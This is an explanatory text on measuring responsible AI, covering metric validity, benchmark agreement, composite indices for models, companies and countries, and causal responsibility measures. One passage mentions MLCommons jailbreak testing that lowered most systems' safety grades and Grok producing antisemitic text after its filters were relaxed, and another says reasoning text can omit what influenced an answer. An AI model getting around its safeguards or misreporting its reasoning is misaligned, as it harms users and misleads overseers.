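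Safety engineers distinguish a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm itself. In the bank's loan trial, the approval rate was 40% for group B and 60% for group A, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio is the measure, the hazard is that the model approves too few people from group B, and the harm is what happens to someone who needed a loan and didn't get one.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, sorted 791 responsible AI measures by what they assess. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how people interact with the output, and 16.2% the input data. The percentages total more than 100% because some measures fall into more than one category. Few measures assess a whole system, and most of those concern its energy use or emissions.

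| Type of harm | A hazard that the measures can reveal | Share of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | An attacker can identify people from the data | 29.2% |
| Social system | Explanations mislead people about how a system works | 25.9% |
| Allocative | One group gets fewer loans or jobs | 25.0% |
| Representational | A model reinforces stereotypes | 13.1% |
| Quality of service | A model works less well for some groups | 6.7% |

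Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Such tracing matters because the rest of the system can cancel an improvement in one component. If the bank raised its model's approval rate for group B, but loan officers overruled more of those approvals, the measure would improve without helping the applicants.

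Guidance on what counts as a bad result is also rare. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Most of the criteria require equality between groups, which real systems seldom achieve exactly. Practitioners often rely instead on the rule of thumb that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The bank's model fails this test. Criteria for transparency can be even vaguer. One is that good explanations should be sparse, but a bank following it would not know whether to give three reasons or ten.

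Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold would suit every use, and they ask researchers to state what result would be unacceptable for their intended use. They also found that only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed how to use a measure for long-term monitoring.

### Reliability and validity

Fairness and transparency are what social scientists call *constructs*, qualities that nobody can observe directly. To measure a construct, they give it an *operational definition*, which specifies something observable and how to turn it into a number. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), an employer measures "employee quality" by a person's average salary over the last three years. The average is easy to calculate, but a good employee who is underpaid would score low.

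In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between what a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures. For example, American healthcare providers used software to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A model like this could predict costs very accurately and still fail to select the patients with the greatest need.

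Jacobs and Wallach begin with the simplest case, in which

measurement = true value + error.

A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results when the quality has not changed. It has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is named after. A tape measure with its first two centimetres missing is reliable but not valid. A person who is 170 cm tall measures 172 cm every time, and averaging many readings does not remove the error. Errors can also differ between groups. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the height difference between the sexes is larger in the profiles than in reality.

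Many American schools rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores, and these ratings can be unreliable. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although the quality of the teaching is very unlikely to have changed so much.

Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
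| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not. |
| Content | Does the definition cover the whole quality and nothing else? | Income alone leaves wealth and education out of social status. |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with those of measures already shown to be valid? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score. |
| Discriminant | Do the results reflect some other quality? | Predicted care costs partly reflected patients' access to care. |
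| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that went into neither the definition nor the data? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers expect of the quality? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, but rich students with low incomes do not. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Teachers taught to the test. |

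Validity is a matter of degree, so a metric can do well on some of these checks and badly on others.

### Three metrics under examination

The bank's trial measured fairness by the ratio of approval rates, with only 100 people in each group. If the bank repeated the trial with new applicants, chance could easily move the ratio from 0.67 to anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. The trial therefore can't reliably show that the ratio is below 0.8, though a larger trial could.

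But a larger trial would not make the ratio a measure of fairness as a whole, because the ratio measures only demographic parity. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people disagree about what it is, not only how to calculate it. They argue that the dispute over COMPAS, the courts' risk tool, was such a disagreement. Its critics compared error rates between Black and white defendants, while its maker compared how often defendants rated high-risk in each group reoffended. Both sides could calculate their metrics correctly and still disagree about which one should matter to a court.

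The consequences can also be perverse. The bank could reach a ratio of 0.8 (40/50) by refusing ten more people from group A, without giving any more loans to group B.

CERScore measures robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. The search for those nearest inputs is partly random, so two runs can give different scores, although a longer search should bring them closer together. Its content validity is a bigger problem, because it counts a change of answer as a weakness even when the change is correct.

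An analyst could instead measure the distance to the nearest input that the model gets *wrong*. In the CERScore example, four applicants owed £3,000, £4,000, £6,000 and £7,000, and the model with the £8,000 limit lent wrongly to anyone who owed between £5,000 and £8,000. The first two applicants were £2,000 and £1,000 away from that range and the other two were in it, so the average distance would be £750. But the better model, with the £5,000 limit, made no mistakes, so it would have no distance to measure and get no score. The analyst would also need to know the right answer for inputs that nobody has seen yet.

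Even a repaired metric would cover only one meaning of "robustness." *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which reports a survey of professionals, cautions that communities may interpret robustness differently, and that respondents who agree with a requirement may not understand it the same way.

Researchers sometimes measure transparency by asking people how much they agree with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". The bank could test the answers' reliability by asking the same applicants again two weeks later.

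To test the question's validity, the bank could send equally detailed letters to approved and refused applicants. If the approved applicants report much better understanding, the answers may partly reflect how pleased they are. The bank could also ask all the applicants to predict the model's decisions on ten new applications. If those who say they understand the process predict no better than the rest, the question measures a feeling of understanding, which may be worth knowing but isn't transparency.

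### Benchmarks that share a name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 language models on 56 *benchmarks*, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Of these benchmarks, 39 were meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias, and 17 were meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning. The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings matched. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the models in much the same order, and their rankings should match more closely than those of benchmarks for different qualities.

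Results from safety benchmarks for the same quality often matched only weakly. Results from benchmarks for different capabilities often matched as closely as results from benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, results matched more closely between benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and BBQ-accuracy is the score for answering them correctly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy correlates more strongly, on average, with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore announce progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

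Weak agreement between benchmarks does not show which one is flawed, or whether any is, because two benchmarks might measure different kinds of bias, both real. Desai and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks under broad labels themselves, because the original papers were often vague about what the benchmarks measured. Their results are therefore more useful for identifying benchmarks that need a closer look than for proving that a particular one is invalid.

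### Faults in the arithmetic

Some metrics have problems that can be found without debating what fairness means. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their work on recommender systems, which choose the jobs, articles or products to show each user. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics to judge whether such systems are fair to users or to the items they recommend.

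These metrics are difficult to check against known answers. Rampisela (2026) points out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that nobody can label a single case as fair or unfair without further information. Showing a job advert to one person may be fair or unfair depending on what everyone else saw.

Rampisela and colleagues found that some metrics divide by zero for certain inputs and so produce no score. Others have end points that no input can reach. For example, a website might have four job adverts and show each of its three users two different ones. The *Gini index*, a common measure of inequality, is the average difference in number of showings between two adverts picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average number of showings per advert. In theory, 0 means perfect equality and scores near 1 mean extreme inequality.

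The website has six showings to divide among four adverts, so it can't show them all equally often. It also can't give all six showings to one advert, because each user sees two different adverts.

| Showings of the four adverts | Gini index | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1 (most equal possible) | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 (least equal possible) | 0.50 | 1 |

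Someone who read 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 might think the website was reasonably fair, although it never showed one of the adverts. Rampisela and colleagues give a similar case in which 0 is meant to be the fairest score and 1 the unfairest. A score of 0.5 looks fairly good on that range, but if the metric can only produce scores from 0.3 to 0.6, it is closer to the unfair end. Their correction is to rescale the score:

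rescaled score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

For 0.5, this gives (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.67. The system is two-thirds of the way from the fairest possible result to the least fair.

A rescaled score of 0 means the result is as fair as possible in that setting, which may still not be fair. In the table's most equal case, two adverts get twice as many showings as the others. The correction also has a problem when only one result is possible. If the website showed every advert to every user, the lowest and highest scores would be equal and the formula would itself divide by zero.

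Some metrics give scores close to 0 even for very unfair systems, which makes almost any system look fair. Rescaling does not always fix this, because typical scores stay bunched near 0 if very high scores are possible but almost never occur.

Other metrics are redundant because they lead to the same conclusions, so a company that reports three of them has not provided three independent pieces of evidence. But metrics with similar names can give different results. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023), an earlier study by the group, found that several metrics for fairness between individual items gave conflicting results. Later work found that metrics of fairness between groups can't replace metrics of fairness between individuals.

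Rampisela and colleagues turn these lessons into five questions for anyone who proposes a new responsible AI metric. The table gives the answers for the bank's ratio of approval rates (the lower rate divided by the higher), assuming 100 applicants in each group.

| Question | Answer for the ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|
| Which inputs make the calculation invalid? | If the bank approves nobody, the ratio is 0/0. |
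| What is the range, and how should people read it? | It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means equal approval rates. |
| Which inputs give the lowest and highest scores? | It is 0 if only one group gets any loans, and 1 if the rates are equal, even at one loan per group. |
| How sensitive is it to changes in the input? | With 40 and 60 approvals, one more in the smaller group raises it from 0.67 to 0.68. With 2 and 3, one more raises it from 0.67 to 1. |
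| Does it lead to the same conclusion as an existing metric? | Not always. The *difference* between the rates is 20 percentage points with 40 and 60 approvals, but only 1 point with 2 and 3. |

Rampisela and colleagues describe their guidelines as the bare minimum. A metric's inventor could answer all five questions well and still measure the wrong thing.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

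People often also want an AI system they can trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's *actual trustworthiness*, which depends on characteristics such as its accuracy and fairness, from its *perceived trustworthiness*, a person's assessment of it. Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people judge it from cues such as test results, a certificate or a well-written explanation. Their judgement is accurate only if relevant cues are available and they notice and correctly interpret them.

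Perceived trustworthiness can be lower or higher than actual trustworthiness. People may reject a good system after seeing it make one mistake, or rely on a poor one because it looks competent. Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish both kinds of trustworthiness from *trust*, a willingness to depend on the system, and from behaviour. A loan officer with 50 applications to finish by five o'clock may follow the model's advice without trusting it.

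*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Questionnaires measure what people think of a system, while technical metrics measure what it can do, and there is little theory about how the two are related. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate their measures or claims. Surveys were the most common method in the other nine, but a survey alone can't establish that a system deserves trust.

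The measures dataset has the same slant. Of its 84 measures of trust, 81 assess how people interact with a system's output. Rismani and colleagues think it would be wrong to design safe AI by maximising people's ratings, but warn that ignoring the ratings could mean missing signs of harm.

Suppose the bank's staff rate two loan models for trustworthiness. One makes the right decision on 90 of 100 test loans and gets an average rating of 3 out of 5. The other is right on 75 but writes a fluent paragraph about each decision, and gets an average of 4.2. If the bank chose the model with the higher rating, it would make 15 more mistakes per 100 loans.

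Such an error can spread because people rely on each other's assessments. If a certifier gave the second model a quality label based on the staff's ratings, other banks might buy the model because of the label, even though no one had compared the ratings with the test results.

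## Combining measures into scores for models, companies and countries

A quality label for an AI system is usually a *composite score*, one number or grade that combines several measurements. Researchers publish such scores for AI models, the companies that develop them and the countries that govern them. One number is far easier for a buyer or a minister to use than a hundred. But whoever builds the score has to decide how far strength on one principle can make up for weakness on another, and the total alone doesn't show what they decided.

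### Four steps to one number

1. *Choose the indicators.* An indicator is a single measured quantity, such as the ratio of two groups' approval rates. Anything the builder leaves out counts for nothing.
2. *Scale them.* Indicators come in different units, so the builder converts them to a common range. *Min-max scaling* gives 0 to the worst value found among the systems, 1 to the best, and places the rest in proportion.
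3. *Weight them.* The builder decides how much each indicator counts.
4. *Combine them*, usually with some kind of average.

Suppose an analyst has scores from 0 to 1 for two systems on three principles, and weights the principles equally.

| | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| System Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

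The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so X's combined score is the cube root of 0.081, or 0.43. X ranks first under one mean and Y under the other, although the measurements are the same.

The choice between the rules is an ethical one. With the arithmetic mean, a gain in one principle makes up for an equal loss in another. Raising X's fairness from 0.9 to 1 increases its score as much as raising its transparency from 0.1 to 0.2. With the geometric mean, the same gain increases the score most when it goes to the lowest-scoring principle. Doubling X's transparency to 0.2 would raise its score to 0.55, while perfect fairness would raise it only to 0.45. A zero for any principle makes the geometric mean zero, even if the zero comes from a badly designed indicator.

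The ranking also depends on the weights. If transparency has weight w and the other two principles share the rest, X's arithmetic mean is 0.9 − 0.8w, and Y's is always 0.6. X leads only while w is below 0.375. With equal weights, w is 0.333, so an analyst who thought transparency slightly more important than the other principles could reverse the ranking.

Even scaling can change how the systems compare. If the analyst applied min-max scaling to these two systems alone, X would get 1, 1 and 0, and Y would get 0, 0 and 1. Their arithmetic means would be 0.67 and 0.33, turning a near tie into a clear win for X. Both geometric means would be zero.

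Real systems can score well on one principle and badly on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes a study in which Cecchini and colleagues scored 11 language models. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but got only 0.39 for avoiding toxic text, while Llama 2 7B got 0.98. Developers can't always improve every principle at once. In another study that Stanford HAI summarises, Kemmerzell and Schreiner tried to improve image classifiers' fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time, and no method improved all four. Adding noise during training to protect privacy made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate. A developer who wants a high composite score therefore has an incentive to sacrifice the principle whose decline lowers that score least.

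### When a minimum is better than an average

An average makes sense when the same people enjoy the gains and bear the losses, and could reasonably accept the exchange. It makes less sense when some people gain and others lose. For example, a loan model's resistance to attack protects the bank but doesn't help an applicant who can't find out why the bank refused the loan. A minimum threshold for each principle suits such cases better. If every principle had to reach 0.5, Y would pass and X would fail, however fair X was.

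Thresholds also suit legal duties, because a company can't make up for illegal discrimination by publishing more documents. But with a threshold of 0.5, a system that scores 0.49 fails while one that scores 0.51 passes, even if the measurement error is larger than the gap between them. A threshold also gives developers who have passed no reason to improve further. One compromise is to require a minimum score on each principle and average the scores only of systems that meet them all, though somebody still has to justify the minimums.

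### Benchmark suites for models

HELM Safety is a suite of tests whose overall score is the mean of five benchmarks. They cover social bias (the BBQ questions), self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. All five measure behaviour, since they score a model's replies to test prompts and award no points for explanations.

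Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI suspects that the benchmarks are no longer fine-grained enough to separate the leading ones. The mean can also hide a serious weakness. A model with 0.98 on four benchmarks and 0.60 on the fifth would average about 0.90, the same as a model with 0.90 on all five. If the 0.60 were for self-harm, the first model would be much riskier for a user in distress. Another problem is that the bias component uses accuracy on BBQ, which partly reflects reasoning ability.

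AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives systems one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", instead of a decimal score. It tests whether a system resists prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and child exploitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi 4 were among the systems graded "Very Good", though both date from 2024 and developers have since released much stronger models.

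MLCommons also ran a trial version of a test with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures. Nearly every system's score fell, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so a buyer could not look up which ones had resisted the jailbreaks. A company that offers a chatbot to the public needs separate grades for ordinary use and deliberate attack, because a combined grade would hide how well the system performs in each.

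Comparing newer models is harder because their developers report few of these results. Stanford HAI checked whether developers had reported results for seven prominent models on nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two. Nearly all the developers had reported results on the main capability benchmarks.

It is difficult to tell whether models with high safety scores do less harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while HELM Safety scores were improving. But many more people were using AI, and the database depends on what people notice and report, so the increase doesn't show that the benchmarks are useless. A fair test would compare incidents per user between high-scoring and low-scoring models.

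A model's score also applies only to the version tested. In July 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok in a way that relaxed its safety filters, so any earlier safety score no longer applied. Soon afterwards, users showed that it would produce antisemitic text and praise Adolf Hitler.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model on which people build many products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored 10 companies that develop such models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13. Each indicator is worth one point. Of the 100, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

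Two researchers score each company separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion. The companies then see their scores and can correct or add to what they have disclosed, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
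| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for information on six | 40.69 | 95 |

The editions did not measure the same thing, so the sharp rise and later collapse in the average scores may not reflect similar changes in transparency. Only 9 of the 2025 indicators are unchanged from 2024. The researchers adapted 36 others from earlier indicators and wrote 55 new ones. They also deliberately made the test harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

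The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI appeared for the first time in 2025 and scored 26, 32 and 14. Without them, the average would have been 45.7.

The largest difficulty may be that scores depend on who supplies the information. In 2024, companies used their reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise in scores to this. In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports scored an average of 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Secretive companies may be less willing to write a report, but the researchers may also have missed information when they had to search for it themselves. They also had an AI agent search these six companies' publications. On average, it found relevant information that they had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed information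 that they had found on 8. The final reports used both sets of findings.

Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which are large drops even for a harder test. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing companies within one year than for measuring how much the industry has changed.

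Giving every indicator one point weights each topic by its number of indicators. Twelve points depend on how a company acquired its data, and only one on whether it discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. Because the total is a simple sum, disclosure on one topic can also make up for a lack of it on another. AI21 Labs earned 92% of the points for data acquisition and none for describing the data's size, languages or subject matter, and still came third with a score of 66.

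The index measures disclosure, so a company can score well without behaving well. For example, some developers rent computers from a cloud provider that doesn't tell them how much energy they used. Under the 2025 rules, such a developer can earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't know and naming the provider. This rule is sensible for measuring openness, but the model's energy use remains unknown. Similarly, IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, shows that IBM publishes a great deal about its Granite 3.3 model, but it doesn't measure how safe the model is.

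Companies get almost no credit for providing explanations. The closest indicator gives a point to companies that let users see the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, but that text can leave out what influenced the answer. No indicator measures whether people affected by a decision can get the reasons for it.

The best evidence that the index does some good is the information that companies released to score better. Whether more open companies cause less harm is harder to establish, because the necessary facts are among those companies disclose least. On average, they earned only 25% of the points for data on how people use their models and 29% of the points for the models' impact.

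### Maturity surveys

To find out what companies do internally, researchers mostly have to ask them. A *maturity survey* places each organisation on a ladder of stages. The one that the consultancy McKinsey carried out with the AI Index has four levels:

1. The organisation has developed basic responsible AI practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
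4. Its practices are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational.

The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. Asia-Pacific (excluding China) had the highest regional average at 2.5, while North America and Latin America both had 2.2.

These averages give the step from level 1 to level 2 the same weight as the step from level 3 to level 4, although starting may be much easier than finishing. They also don't show how much companies within a region differ. A region where half the companies were at level 1 and half at level 4 would average 2.5, the same as Asia-Pacific. The answers come from business leaders, who may not know what happens in their technical teams or may want their company to look good. None of the four levels mentions explanations, so a company could reach the top level without giving any if it did not consider them necessary.

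The same survey's answers about AI incidents don't show less harm. In both years, 8% of organisations reported having had incidents. Among those, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that called their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. More mature companies may notice more incidents, or may use AI more. Settling this would require comparing incidents at companies at low and high maturity levels that use AI to a similar extent, rather than looking at overall averages.

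Research on companies' practices has a similar gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and more companies were using toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lacked training and support from their organisations. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal what staff do and what gets in their way, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a practice reduces harm. Deng and colleagues want regulators to prioritise substantive accountability over procedural compliance, which would mean giving companies less credit for having a policy and more for what it achieves.

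Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) are also concerned about self-assessment. In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, they propose scoring an AI system's trustworthiness with PageRank and TrustRank, algorithms developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Ethical requirements and their components take the place of web pages, and the algorithms calculate how trust spreads along the connections. This would make the last steps of an assessment less subjective. But somebody still has to decide which components to include and how they connect, and those decisions affect the result much as weights do in an ordinary composite score.

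### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, ranks countries. For the second edition of its index, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, describe how more than 160 researchers and reviewers assessed 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. There are 38 indicators:

- 17 cover government policy on topics such as children's rights, or transparency and explainability;
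- 5 cover the part that civil society organisations play;
- 15 cover general conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and come from existing datasets;
- 1 records governments' use of AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

On each policy topic, a country can earn 16 points for a framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline, and 6 for government programmes. The last column of the table shows the score for an invented country's law on transparency and explainability.

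| What earns points | Maximum | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document (a guideline gets 7 and a draft 1) | 12 | Binding law: 12 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Government consulted interested groups | 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Provisions for carrying it out | 1 | Names a responsible body but requires no monitoring: 0.5 |
| Coverage of the topic | 1 | Half: 0.5 |
| Framework, before any reduction | 16 | 15 |
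| Framework, after a 10% reduction for exempting defence and security | | 13.5 |
| Government programmes, at 2 points each | 6 | Two: 4 |
| Total | 22 | 17.5 |

Dividing by 22 puts the total on a scale from 0 to 100, so the country gets 79.5 for this topic. It would still get 61 with no programmes. A country with a perfect framework and no programme to carry it out would get 73. The researchers count programmes without judging whether they work, so this part of the index mostly rewards written policy.

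When a country has two frameworks on a topic, the researchers average their scores, so adding a weaker framework lowers the country's score. If the invented country also published a non-binding guideline worth 8.5 points, its framework score would drop from 13.5 to 11, and its score for the topic from 79.5 to 68, even though its existing law would still be in force.

The 37 indicators other than the one on unacceptable risk fall into five dimensions: labour and skills, ethics and sustainability, trust and safety, inclusion and diversity, and governments' own use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, policy counts for 60%, civil society for 10% and general conditions for 30%. If the invented country averages 50 for policy on ethics and sustainability, 20 for civil society and 60 for conditions, its score for the dimension is

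0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 50.

The five dimensions count equally, so if the other four scores are 60, 40, 55 and 45, the country's overall score is also 50 before any penalty.

The weights come from an exercise for the first edition, in which the project's core team divided 100 points according to what they thought relevant and how good the data were. The weights reflect the team's belief that government action is the main driver of responsible AI. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because evidence about it is harder to compare between countries.

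Transparency and explainability is one of four policy topics in its dimension, so it makes up 1/5 × 60% × 1/4, or 3%, of the overall score. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources is one of two general conditions in the same dimension, so it also makes up 3% (1/5 × 30% × 1/2). A country can therefore gain as much from hydroelectric dams as from all its policies on explaining AI. In the index's statistical audit, leaving out low-carbon electricity changed countries' ranks more than leaving out any other indicator.

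In the middle of the table, a difference of three points can move a country roughly seven places. Nigeria came 38th with a score of 45.93, according to *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026). Thailand came 60th with 36.99, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026). The two countries are 22 places and about 9 points apart.

### The penalty for unacceptable systems

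A government that uses AI for social scoring or to discriminate in public services should not be able to offset this with a good training programme. The index therefore lowers a country's overall score if researchers find documented cases in any of seven categories, which also include biometric surveillance, disinformation and AI weapons. The researchers count at most one case per category.

| Documented cases | Score multiplied by | Result for a country on 50 |
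|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 45.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 45 |

The penalty affected 35 countries. It is a compromise between an average and a threshold, but much closer to an average. A country scoring 50 with four unacceptable systems would still rank above a country scoring 44 with none. The higher-scoring country would lose 2 points for the first system, less than it could gain from low-carbon electricity. The deduction shrinks with each further system and is zero for the fifth, so a government with many such systems has little reason to stop using one of them. A threshold could, for example, bar any country with a documented case from the top half of the table.

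Errors in the evidence would matter more with a threshold, though, and the evidence is uneven. Researchers can count only cases that journalists, campaigners or others have documented. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. A secretive government might therefore avoid a penalty that a country with a free press would receive because its reporters uncovered similar cases.

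### How far to trust a country's rank

The audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, varying how the measures were scaled, weighted and combined. Each country's published range covers its ranks under the 15 methods closest to the index's own, excluding its highest and lowest.

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Nigeria | 38 | 36–46 |
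| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Thailand | 60 | 49–60 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Norway's first place is secure, but South Africa could be in the top half or well below it, depending on choices on which reasonable people might differ. The ranges also leave out the choice that changed the ranks most, combining the scores for policy, civil society and general conditions with a geometric mean. The auditors had already reduced the effect of the geometric mean by adding 50 to each score before taking it and subtracting 50 afterwards. With the same adjustment on a scale of 0 to 100, system X would score 56 instead of 43, still behind system Y's 60.

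Adeleke and colleagues defend the arithmetic mean by arguing that AI governance is new, so many countries still have zeros and a geometric mean would lower their scores sharply. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage beginners, but it also lets a country offset weak safeguards with strong training. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reports that Jordan scored 61.91 for labour and skills, 43.44 for public services, 39.03 for trust and safety, and only 30.82 for ethics and sustainability. The arithmetic mean of these four dimensions is 43.8 and the geometric mean is 42.4, so the choice makes little difference for a profile like Jordan's, though it matters much more for countries with scores near zero.

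A high rank is weak evidence that people are safer, whichever mean the builders use. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether policies work or measure AI's real effects on human rights. In its own summary of the results, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance warns that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement needed to protect people.

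The EU's AI Act shows how wide that gap can be. The researchers treated the Act as equivalent to a national law, which helped EU members, including several in the top ten. Their evidence ends in September 2025, but the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring will not apply until December 2027. A member state could therefore earn points for protections that a refused loan applicant could not yet use.

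## Measuring how far someone is responsible for an outcome

Scores for models, companies and countries don't show who is responsible for a particular refused loan. Porter and colleagues' causal test gives only a yes or no for each actor. Other researchers have proposed ways to measure how responsible each actor is. Most of these cover only causal responsibility, meaning how much an actor contributed to an outcome, not legal liability or moral fault.

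### How close an act came to being decisive

The simplest causal test is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. It works for an election that a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, because any one of the six could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by letting other things change first. An act counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes. Its degree of responsibility is

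1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the act becomes decisive. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one voter's choice matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election nothing else has to change, and each of the six has a degree of 1.

Suppose a bank lets two models and a clerk vote on each loan, and the majority decides. All three vote to refuse a loan. If one of the models had voted to approve, the clerk's vote would have been decisive, so the clerk's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is each model's. If the vote had been 2–1 to refuse, the two that voted to refuse would each have a degree of 1 and the third would have 0.

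These numbers add up to 1.5 after the 3–0 vote and to 2 after the 2–1 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The measure also works for facts. The applicant with the wrong credit file scored 37 on the bank's single model and needed 60.

| Fact | What would make it decisive | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Debt recorded as £10,000 | Nothing else: at £2,500 the score is 60 | 1 |
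| Income of £30,000 | Nothing else: at £45,000 the score is 60 | 1 |
| Hidden 8-point penalty | Ten years in the job instead of five: the score is then 52 with the penalty and 60 without it | 1/2 |

The applicant's true income gets the same degree of responsibility as the false debt, although nobody did anything wrong by reporting the income. The measure also ignores the size of each change, so five more years in a job count as one change.

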